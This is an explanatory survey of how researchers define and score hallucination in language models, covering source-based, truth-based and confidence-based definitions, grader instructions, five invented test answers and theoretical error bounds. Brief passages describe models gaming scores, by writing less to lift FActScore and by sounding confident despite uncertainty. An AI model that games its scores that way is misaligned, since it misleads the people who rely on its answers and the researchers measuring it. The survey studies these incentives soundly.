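# Unusual answers and the definition of hallucination in language models

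## What the dispute is about

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Their output is fluent whether or not it is true, and researchers call it hallucination when a model states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for Kalai's birthday and got three wrong dates.

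Few people would object to the word there. Objections start when a checker applies it to a true statement missing from the answer key, a guess that the model offered as a guess, or a made-up event in a short story. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that two competent researchers might label in opposite ways. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

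The dispute is about whether the label "hallucination" means that an answer is false or that it differs from what the checker expected. This matters because developers compare models by their hallucination rates and can also train models on the same scores. If they do, a mistaken label changes what later models produce.

### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and clean a very large body of text. In pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the numerical strengths of the model's connections after each wrong prediction. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which is good at continuing text.

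Nothing in pre-training marks a sentence as true or false. As OpenAI points out, the model gets only examples of fluent language and must approximate their overall pattern. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent rules, but a person's birthday follows no such rule. OpenAI compares this to asking an algorithm to learn pets' birthdays from their photographs, a task on which it would always make errors, however advanced it was.

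Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. For mathematics and computer code, developers can replace the raters with an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Human ratings lack such a check and record what raters like, so if raters prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, training can pass that preference on to the model.

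### How an output is scored

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole is not very informative. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a scoring method with two steps. A program splits the output into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and then checks each of them against a chosen knowledge source, such as an encyclopedia. The score is a simple fraction:

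score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the output

If a biography contains ten claims and the source supports eight, it scores 0.8. A model's overall score is the average over the requests it answers, so refusals don't count.

That fraction counts only claims that the source supports, so a true claim that the source omits lowers the score as much as a false one. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the underlying assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are tolerable for a footballer's birthplace but much less so for an open question in medicine. The method also ignores what an answer leaves out, as *FActScore* acknowledges, so a model can raise its score by writing less, especially by dropping the details least likely to appear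 in the source.

For short questions, the checker normally has a list of reference answers and gives the whole response one label. OpenAI distinguishes three outcomes for such questions: accurate answers, errors, and abstentions, in which the model declines to guess.

A person, a formula or another model can do the labelling. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, used all three on the same 900 pairs of questions and answers. Their human annotators compared each answer with the reference and could consult outside sources if that was inconclusive. Two annotators independently labelled 300 of the pairs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so people can apply this kind of label fairly consistently.

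Researchers can score answers more cheaply by comparing them automatically with a reference answer. ROUGE-L measures how many words the answer shares with the reference in the same order. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts instead of their words. An entailment model estimates whether the answer follows from the reference. The researcher then picks a cut-off and counts any answer that scores below it as a hallucination. For ROUGE-L, the earlier studies that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed mostly set the cut-off at 0.3 or 0.5.

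A model judge follows written instructions, so its judgments depend heavily on their wording. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) includes instructions that require a hallucination-free answer to contain only facts "directly supported by the input context", make no unsupported claims or assumptions, and add no "speculative or imagined details". These rules are sensible for a summary of a contract, but a judge that applied them to answers to a request for new research ideas would mark down what the user had asked for.

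### Unusual, unsupported and false

People arguing about hallucination tend to conflate three properties of an answer. An answer is unusual if few people, or few runs of a model, would give it. It is unsupported if the reference does not contain enough evidence for it, so whether it is unsupported depends on which reference the checker uses. It is false if it does not match the facts, and an unusual or unsupported answer can still be true.

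Falsehoods can be very common. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the language models of its time on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true answer about glass and reflections, while the largest gave seven years of bad luck as the answer. Lin and colleagues call the second answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely given the model's training text. Those models are now obsolete, but the example still shows why an expected answer can't be assumed to be true.

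A claim that a reference doesn't mention may still be true. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish such claims from those the reference contradicts. Under the standard they call reference faithfulness, the reference must support every claim. Factual correctness forbids only claims that contradict the reference or are specific and untrue. The two standards give the same result for a bare correct answer and for a plainly wrong one, but different results for a correct answer that adds a true claim the reference doesn't mention.

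Reference answers can also be wrong, and Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, found incorrect ones in TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's makers had asked an outside validator to choose between one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions. The validator disagreed with them on 7 per cent, though they suspected that some of the disagreements were the validator's own mistakes.

In the extreme case, a definition of hallucination doesn't consider truth at all. Applied literally, the formal definition in the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a response as a hallucination if it differs in form from every listed answer, even if it paraphrases one of them. The survey acknowledges that this is odd and leaves it to better metrics to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

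Both sides of the dispute appeal to creativity, so it needs a definition too. Psychologists usually require a creative product to be both novel and useful, which *Taking the U S Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2019) calls "by far the most common" kind of definition. Useful here means successful at the task, such as being valid for a proof or interesting for a story. A random string of letters is new but useless. An invented court case is also new, but it is worse than useless to a lawyer, so novelty alone does not make it creative.

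*The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column in Communications of the ACM, raises the question of how far hallucinations can count as creative. It sorts requests by whether anyone can check the result. A list of capitals has a source of truth, unlike a poem. Computer code allows many inventive solutions, but a test can still decide whether each one works. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) instead draws the line by purpose, treating creativity as deliberate and hallucination as something that the designer or user did not want. The earlier column contains an objection to this distinction if the purpose is meant to be the model's, since a model intends neither. The distinction is still usable if the purpose is the user's, because a checker can find out what the user asked for.

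### Five test answers

The following answers are all invented. Each combines the properties in a different way.

1. A fabricated citation. A student asks for a study on whether honeybees sleep. The model produces "Halvorsen and Pike (2014), 'Nocturnal Rest in Honeybee Foragers', *Journal of Apicultural Physiology*". There is no such article and no such journal.
2. A correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference reads "Canberra". The model produces "Canberra, which replaced Melbourne as the seat of the federal parliament in 1927".
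3. A true answer that contradicts a common belief. To the question "Are bats blind?" the model produces "No. Bats can see, and many fruit bats find food mainly by sight and smell".
4. An untested hypothesis presented as a hypothesis. A parish council asks why the swifts have left its church tower. The model produces "One possibility, which I have not seen anyone test, is that the new slate roof makes the nest holes too hot in June. A thermometer in each hole would be a start".
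5. Invented events in a requested story. A user asks for a tale about a lighthouse, and the model produces one in which the keeper teaches a seal to ring the fog bell.

| Test answer | Unusual? | Unsupported by the reference? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fabricated citation | Not in appearance | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Extra true detail | Slightly | Yes, the detail | No |
| 3. Against common belief | Yes | Depends on who wrote the reference | No |
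| 4. Stated hypothesis | Often | Yes | Unknown |
| 5. Requested fiction | Often | Yes | Not offered as fact |

The fabricated citation is the one clear falsehood, and it also looks the most ordinary of the answers. Real fabrications seem to share this trait. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined non-existent references in scientific papers and matched the listed authors to real people where they could. Those people had published 68.8 per cent more than the authors in a comparable set of genuine citations. The invented references tended to name well-known researchers, so a checker that looked for odd answers would do badly at catching them.

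The Canberra answer shows how a formula can give a wrong result even when it is calculated correctly. In its common form, ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the reference that the answer contains (1 word out of 1) and the share of the answer that the reference contains (1 word out of 13). The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller fraction, so the score is about 0.14. With a cut-off of 0.3, the answer is counted as a hallucination, while the single word "Canberra" scores a perfect 1.

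Whether the answer about bats passes depends on the reference it is checked against. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false by their standard no matter how many people accept it. The answer about bats would pass if the reference writer followed that rule and fail if the writer went by the proverb.

The hypothesis about the swifts is only that the new roof may make the nest holes too hot, which is still untested. A program that extracts "the new roof makes the nest holes too hot" and checks that has changed the claim before judging it. Liu and colleagues warn against this, saying that "X is true" and "X is likely true" should be kept separate. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, followed a similar rule. They labelled a fabricated claim as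 a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but treated a wrong answer with stated uncertainty as an ordinary error. Under that rule, the hypothesis would not count as a hallucination even if it turned out to be wrong when the temperatures were measured.

### What each mistake costs

A checker can accept a falsehood or reject a good answer, and the harm from accepting falsehoods is much better documented. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the increase over that earlier rate. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025, with the last months of the year projected from the trend up to August. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions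 and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references had survived review. A separate study in *The Lancet*, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 by early 2026.

False citations in court raise the same problem. In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, admitted that it had put AI-hallucinated cases before the High Court. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that a prosecutor's written record later relied on a decision called *R v J*, which does not exist. The court did not explain how the citation got there, so it is unclear whether AI produced it. The court held that the error did not affect the outcome.

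False alarms are also a problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 instances that an automatic verifier had flagged in answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations, 235 were verifier errors, and 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. The audit does not record how many of the 235 were unusual answers, so it shows that over-flagging occurs but not whether it affects unusual answers more than others.

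That is harder to find out, because a rejected answer seldom leaves a record. Zhao and colleagues could count fabricated citations because authors had published them. If a filter deletes the suggestion about the slate roof, the parish council never reads it and nobody measures the temperature in the nest holes.

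## Definitions of hallucination and what each one counts

Whether a filter deletes the suggestion about the slate roof depends on which definition of hallucination it uses, and designers can choose from many. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched 14 research databases for papers from 2013 to October 2023 and found 333 that gave or borrowed a definition of the term for language models. Their definitions differed, and some papers gave the term contradictory characteristics. The term originally had a positive meaning. In computer vision around 2000, it meant adding plausible pixels to a low-resolution picture to make the picture more useful.

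### Comparing an output with its source

In machine translation, "hallucination" came to describe an undisputed fault, a translation that has little or nothing to do with its input. Koehn and Knowles, whom Maleki and colleagues quote, wrote in 2017 of translations that were "often quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". Two years later, Lee and colleagues studied how small changes to a sentence could produce such translations. An unusual but accurate translation does not count as a hallucination under this definition because it is still about the input.

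Researchers studying summarization then greatly widened the term. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues defined a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. This is reasonable for summaries, because readers want to know what the document contains. If a summary of a company's results correctly stated the chief executive's age, but the results document did not mention it, the summary would mislead readers about what the document contains.

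Ji and colleagues (2023) popularised two names for ways a summary can stray from its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when revenue missed forecasts in the article but beat them in the summary. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that may well be true but that nobody can verify from the source, such as the chief executive's age when the article doesn't give it.

According to Liu and colleagues, Ji's survey and many later papers expanded "source" to include outside databases and general knowledge of the world. This changed the meaning of "unsupported". A checker can read a whole article and confirm that the age is missing, but can't read everything that is known. A checker that finds no support for a claim may therefore have looked in the wrong place, or there may be no support to find because the claim is new.

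Recent papers still use the wide definition. In *HalluScore*, a set of 827 test questions in Arabic, Alansari and Luqman (2026) distinguish factual hallucinations, which contradict verifiable knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations. A faithfulness hallucination is output that the input doesn't support, "even if it is factually correct". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the term to unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable", so a claim can count as a hallucination even if no one has shown it to be false.

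*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) applies the same idea to images. Its annotators had to mark a description as a hallucination if it was wrong or "more specific than it should be". "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination if the photograph shows an ordinary tropical beach, even if the beach is in Thailand, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

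OpenAI's definition, "plausible but false statements", is much narrower because it doesn't count a statement just for being missing from the reference. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, also starts from truth but would count any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true. His example is a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but he played for the other team.

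### Comparing an output with the training data

Some definitions use the model's training text as the source for checking its output. According to Liu and colleagues, *HalluLens* tests for extrinsic hallucination relative to pre-training data. Such a test can help a developer distinguish a model that distorted its training data from one that accurately repeated a mistake in it.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* goes further and names a "procedural hallucination", in which every statement in the response is true. With X for the training data and s for a statement in the response, the condition is:

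every s is true, and no single item x in X supports any s

According to the survey, such an answer is right only by coincidence, so the model is unreliable even when it is correct. That is persuasive for a lucky guess at a stranger's birthday, but the formula tests each training item separately. Suppose one text states that a moth feeds on a single plant and another that the plant grows on a single island. A model that concludes that the moth can feed only on that island has reasoned correctly, but the formula would count the conclusion as a hallucination because neither text alone supports it. The survey's explanation refers to flawed reasoning or missing evidence, neither of which applies here, so the formula is probably broader than intended.

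### Requiring confidence

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only confident errors count as hallucinations. They call a response confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that confident errors are more dangerous because the reader has no cue to check them.

Most researchers seem to think hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but few seem to do so in their own papers. Kim and colleagues examined text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should make the distinction, but four said their own paper had done so.

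They then divide errors by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions and settings for how the model picks its words. If any attempt produces the right answer, the original error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know it was Noah. If every attempt fails and none expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. If every attempt fails but at least one expresses uncertainty, the label is "expressed uncertainty", which does not count as a hallucination.

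These labels apply to a question and a model together, which gives some odd results for single answers. If a model replies "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase correctly, the formal definition counts this as a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, though the model has stated nothing false. A confident error can also fail to count as a hallucination if the model never gets the question right and hedges on one paraphrase. The verbal definition (wrong and confident) works better than the formal one for judging a single answer.

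The distinction matters for cautious answers. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination and found that the detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors.

### The two standards as formulas

Valjakka and colleagues write reference faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas, which makes the difference exact. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the answer. "R ⊨ c" means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, "R ⊭ c" that it doesn't, and "R ⊨ ¬c" that it contradicts the claim. An answer is a hallucination under each standard if it contains at least one claim c that meets the condition:

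reference faithfulness: R ⊭ c

factual correctness: R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and untrue

An extrinsic addition always meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if it is untrue and specific, such as a date or a name.

Both formulas apply to the whole answer, so "Canberra, which replaced Sydney in 1927" would fail both because of the false detail, even though the main answer is correct. The factual-correctness formula allows true additions to the reference, but its first half counts any claim that contradicts the reference as a hallucination, even if the reference is wrong.

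### Reference worlds and a third verdict

Liu and colleagues argue that all these definitions have the same structure and differ in what counts as true. Their framework has four parts.

The first is the reference world model, W, the standard of truth for the task. It consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which combinations are allowed. It can be a single article, a database or a chess program that knows the position on the board. The view function, V, selects the part of that world relevant to the request, which in their examples is what the model can see. A conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree. Finally, a truth function, T, takes the user's input x and a claim c and returns one of three values: true, false or unknown. The definition is then short:

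an output is a hallucination if, and only if, T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in it

One of their examples is the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model has no document to consult, so its view is empty. It answers that Haruki Murakami won for novels about alienation and surrealism. Jon Fosse won, so the first claim is false. The answer counts as a hallucination even though the description of Murakami's themes is true and the model had no document.

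The Sherlock Holmes case shows the effect of the conflict policy. If the reference world W is the passage about Baker Street and the conflict policy P lets nothing outside the passage override it, the model's reply that Holmes has no real address contradicts the passage, so T returns false and the reply is a hallucination. If W is the real world and P lets real-world facts override the passage, the reply is true and is not a hallucination. The model, question and reply are the same in both cases. The two researchers who disagreed about the label had each assumed a different W and P without stating them.

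The value "unknown" matters most for unusual answers. In another example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and the model has an encyclopedia entry explaining that the country has no real capital. The model names a capital anyway and adds that Freedonia has two million people. The claim about the capital is false, but the population claim is unknown because no document confirms or contradicts it, so it isn't a hallucination. Liu and colleagues write that when a checker cannot evaluate a claim, it should mark the claim as unknown or ambiguous instead of automatically treating it as a hallucination.

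The choice of definition can noticeably change a score. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) divided the outputs of several cooperating models into 85,022 claims and classed 77,293 as supported, 5,540 as hallucinated and 2,189 as unverifiable for lack of evidence. Counting only the claims classed as hallucinated gives a hallucination rate of 6.5 per cent. Including the unverifiable claims raises it to 9.1 per cent.

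Liu and colleagues present their definition as covering the earlier ones, but it covers Maynez's definition for summaries only with an extra assumption. Maynez counts a true fact as a hallucination if it is missing from the article. In Liu's framework, a fact that the article neither states nor denies would normally be unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination. To get Maynez's result, the evaluator must treat whatever the article omits as false. Liu's summary example does include a rule that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". That rule is harmless for one news story, but for an encyclopedia it would make every discovery since the last edition count as false.

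The framework's account of causes also does not match its formal definition. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. They exclude cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound sure anyway. Yet their formal definition depends only on the claims in the output. Only the formal definition is usable, because a checker who reads a false sentence cannot see why the model produced it.

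They also concede that no complete reference world exists for open questions, so an evaluator must pick a bounded, dated reference such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. A score then measures consistency with that snapshot. A new claim that the snapshot doesn't cover is not counted as a hallucination, but a correct claim that contradicts the snapshot is.

### Why "X is likely" is a different claim from "X"

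Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a statement about the probability of X, not about X itself. If the swifts left because of building noise, "the new roof makes the nest holes too hot" could be false, but "one possibility is that the new roof makes them too hot" would still have been reasonable to write before anyone measured.

Their framework covers "X is likely" only if the model makes it falsifiable, for example by writing that X is 70 per cent likely. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence about the estimate, since X could turn out false even if 70 per cent was a good estimate. A checker would need many such estimates to see whether roughly seven in ten came true.

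A score that ignored hedged errors would reward vagueness, because a model could begin every sentence with "possibly" and never be wrong. "I think there is a 2014 study by Halvorsen and Pike" still sends the student looking for a study that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues would answer that the hedge at least warns the student to check. That is a good reason to record hedged errors separately, but the hedge doesn't make the answer useful.

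### What graders are told

Instructions for model judges put these definitions into practice. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions that count an answer as a factuality hallucination if it contains anything false or inaccurate, or anything "not verifiable against widely accepted knowledge or external facts". The examples given are fabricated statistics, events that never happened and bad arithmetic, all of which are false. But the rule also covers claims that can't be verified, even if they are true, so an answer that proposes an untested hypothesis counts as a hallucination.

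*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a different instruction for each of five kinds of hallucination. Three of these instructions would treat the same unsupported claim in different ways.

The instruction for factual contradiction requires reliable evidence that a claim is false. It exempts claims that are "merely unsupported", uncertain, subjective or hard to check.

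Their instruction for factual fabrication covers statements that the model presents as established fact. Such a statement counts if the model invented it, if available reliable sources can't substantiate it, or if it is a disputed or speculative assertion "lacking substantial supporting evidence or broad consensus". A judge could read this phrase as requiring that an assertion lack both evidence and consensus, or only one of them. On the second reading, a well-evidenced finding that most people reject counts as a hallucination.

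The two tests in this instruction are also inconsistent. The test for a hallucination applies only to statements presented as established fact, while the test for a clean answer rules out any unverifiable claim, without mentioning how the model presents it. The hypothesis about the swifts meets neither test. Under the general orders, the judge must choose "hallucinated" only if a claim meets the first test and "not hallucinated" otherwise, so a careful judge would let the hypothesis pass, though a hasty one might not.

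To identify the third kind, context inconsistency, judges must compare the response with a supplied document and mark unsupported additions as hallucinations "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world". This is almost the same as the older standard for summaries.

Some graders do not check whether an answer is true. Valjakka and colleagues describe a study by Farquhar and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 judged whether a sentence-length answer meant the same as the expected answer. No one separately checked whether the answer was correct.

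The available labels matter as much as the instructions. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) compares the labels in many test sets. HaluEval has only two, hallucinated or not, so its results don't distinguish contradictions from unsupported additions. A judge with only those two labels has to mark a true extra detail as one or the other. ANAH separates contradictory from unverifiable statements and has another label for sentences with no factual content. FaithBench, a test set of summaries, has a "benign" label for acceptable hallucinations.

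### The five test answers under each definition

The table applies these definitions and grading rules literally to the five test answers. If a definition requires a source and the user supplied none, the table uses the reference answer or the request itself as the source. "Yes" means the answer is a hallucination under that rule.

| Definition or grading rule | 1. Fabricated citation | 2. Extra true detail | 3. Against common belief | 4. Stated hypothesis | 5. Requested fiction |
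|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the input (translation) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Unsupported by the source (Maynez and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupported by the training data (*HalluLens*) | Yes | No | Depends | Probably | Yes |
| Plausible but false (OpenAI) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Leads the reader to believe something untrue (Reiter) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
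| Factual correctness (Valjakka and colleagues) | Yes | No | Depends | No | No |
| False in the reference world (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | Depends | No | No |
| Wrong and confident (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | No | Depends | No | No |
| False or not verifiable (Liang and colleagues) | Yes | No | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Contradicted by reliable evidence (Liu, Xue and colleagues) | Probably not | No | No | No | No |
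| Fabrication or overclaim (Liu, Xue and colleagues) | Yes | No | Depends | No | No |

Two of the definitions can miss the fabricated citation. The translation definition doesn't count it because it is on topic. The contradiction rule is more worrying. It requires evidence that a claim is false, so that merely unsupported claims aren't counted. For a journal that never existed, the usual evidence is that no database lists it, and a strict judge could decide that this only makes the citation unsupported. Liu, Xue and colleagues avoid this by listing invented studies under fabrication, so their two rules have to be used together. A designer who adopted only the contradiction rule would exempt some fake references as well as good hypotheses.

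Only the summary definition counts the extra detail about Canberra as a hallucination, because the one-word reference doesn't mention 1927. The other definitions either allow sources beyond the reference or cover only false statements. The detail passes the training-data test assuming that some training text about Australian history mentions the move, which is very likely.

The answer about bats is the most uncertain case. Under the summary definition, factual correctness, the reference-world framework and Kim's definition, it fails if the reference answer repeats the proverb. The training text probably contains both the proverb and zoology, so it both supports and contradicts the answer. Under the two rules that mention accepted knowledge or consensus, the result depends on whose knowledge counts. Zoologists agree that bats can see, but a judge that went by what most people believe might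 fail the answer. OpenAI's and Reiter's definitions depend only on the truth, and the contradiction rule requires reliable evidence, so the answer passes all three.

The definitions disagree about the stated hypothesis because they treat unknown claims differently. Those that require support for a claim count it as a hallucination, because no document shows that the roof overheats the nests. Relative to the training data, it is only "probably" a hallucination, since someone may have written about slate and swifts before. The other definitions don't count it, because they require a claim that is false or that the model presents as established, and the hypothesis is neither. These classifications assume that the checker keeps the words "one possibility".

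The story also counts as a hallucination under the same three rules, because the request doesn't mention a seal. It doesn't count under the others only because a story doesn't assert its events as facts. Most of these rules exclude fiction with a phrase such as "factual claim" or "established fact", while OpenAI's short definition relies on readers' common sense. Belikova and Rykov restrict their whole study to declarative content that can be true or false. In the reference-world framework, an evaluator could also use the story as the reference. The seal would then be true, and a later chapter that turned it into a walrus would contain the hallucination.

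### The dispute over the word

Maleki and colleagues report two objections to the term "hallucination" that Østergaard and a co-author raised in a psychiatric journal. The first is that the term is inaccurate, because a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, while a language model has no senses and its errors come from its data and prompts. The second is that the metaphor links machine errors to a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, and may undermine efforts to reduce stigma.

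The most popular alternatives to "hallucination" have similar problems. "Confabulation" means filling gaps in memory with false stories, without intending to deceive. That seems closer to what a model does, but it too is a medical term that describes patients. Kim and colleagues object that it fits only errors that persist however the question is phrased, so they keep "hallucination" as the general term. They cite a study in which about 40 per cent of researchers preferred "fabrication".

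A deeper objection is that "hallucination" implies a lapse from normal, accurate perception. A model predicts likely text whether the result is true or false, so on this view neither its true sentences nor its false ones come from perception. Several of the alternative terms that Maleki and colleagues collected reflect this idea, such as "stochastic parroting", which means repeating patterns in the training data without understanding. The objection is strongest for base models, because pre-training never marks a sentence as true or false. It is weaker where developers later train a model against automatic checks of its answers in mathematics or code. In either case, the objection describes how a model produces text and does not help a checker decide which sentences to reject.

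Liu and colleagues reply that "hallucination" is too entrenched for anyone to ban or replace, and that researchers should instead state which reference world they mean. Maleki and colleagues would prefer more specific words, but their own list supports the reply, because it includes two papers that define "fabrication" differently and a third that uses the word without defining it. Under a new name, researchers would still disagree about whether to count true claims that lack support.

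A new name also wouldn't settle the borderline cases that Reiter describes. Readers of one basketball report disagreed over whether a sentence about a team's "frontcourt" was false, because some took the word to mean three players and others two. It is unclear whether a tourist attraction 10 kilometres away is "close". A medical summary that contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer" must contain an error, but the checker may not know where it is.

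Reiter's main complaint is that researchers treat hallucination as a yes-or-no property and then count the hallucinations. In a summary of a medical consultation, falsely saying that the patient was vomiting is a serious error, but falsely saying that the patient's wife was vomiting probably won't affect the patient's care. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations do harm.

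## What theory says about errors and rare truths

Mathematical work on hallucination avoids the dispute over definitions by assuming that every possible output has already been sorted into valid and invalid. Researchers then study how often a model must produce invalid output, and how much valid output it must give up to avoid doing so. The results matter for unusual truths because, when a true statement is missing from the training text, a model may have no way to distinguish it from a false one.

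### Why base models make errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, divide a set X of plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A text with any falsehood belongs in E, and "I don't know" belongs in V. They assume the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains some, so real base models may well make more errors than the theorem requires.

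They then relate writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every text a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, the model's answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Theorem 1 connects the quiz to the model's own writing:

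err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the quiz that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ compares two probabilities for the texts above the cut-off: the total that the model gives them and the total they have in the source of the training text. A model with a small δ is calibrated, in a weak sense. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the training text better.

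For example, suppose the plausible texts are statements of 100 people's birthdays, with 365 possible dates for each person. That makes 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The true ones are equally common in the source, but the training sample includes only 80 of them. A calibrated model could give each of those 80 a probability of 1 per cent and spread the remaining 20 per cent evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people. Each of these has a probability of 1 in 36,500, just below the cut-off of 1 in 36,400, so the model classifies them all as errors in the quiz. This is wrong for the 20 true ones, which make up a tenth of the quiz. By the theorem, the model must generate errors at least 2 × 0.1 − 100/36,400 of the time, or 19.7 per cent. Its actual error rate is 19.9 per cent.

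The 20 missing birthdays are the rare truths in this example, and each has the same probability as each of the 7,280 false dates for the same people. A filter that removed improbable statements would remove both. The model can produce a missing birthday by luck, but it will produce about 364 wrong dates for each right one.

An uncalibrated model can avoid the errors that the theorem predicts. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, so the preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. But the only truths such a system can produce are those its makers put in and those it can calculate.

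### Facts that appear once

Theorem 3 in the same paper covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For each question, one answer is correct at random, and knowing the answers to other questions doesn't help. Let N be the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

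err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This example simplifies slightly by ignoring the subtracted terms, which matter when the training set is small. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 19 per cent for a billion training examples, but only about 8 per cent for a million.

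Facts seen once determine the error rate because they indicate how many facts the model hasn't seen at all. A birdwatcher who has recorded many species only once can expect to meet new ones. Alan Turing turned this intuition into an estimate that the probability of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations that have occurred once. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model gets once-seen facts wrong, since it could memorise them. In practice, though, a model may fail to retain a detail it saw once, and the true detail is then as hard to tell from a plausible falsehood as if the model had never seen it.

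In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, which in some cases halved hallucination. The effect was strongest where many facts appeared only once.

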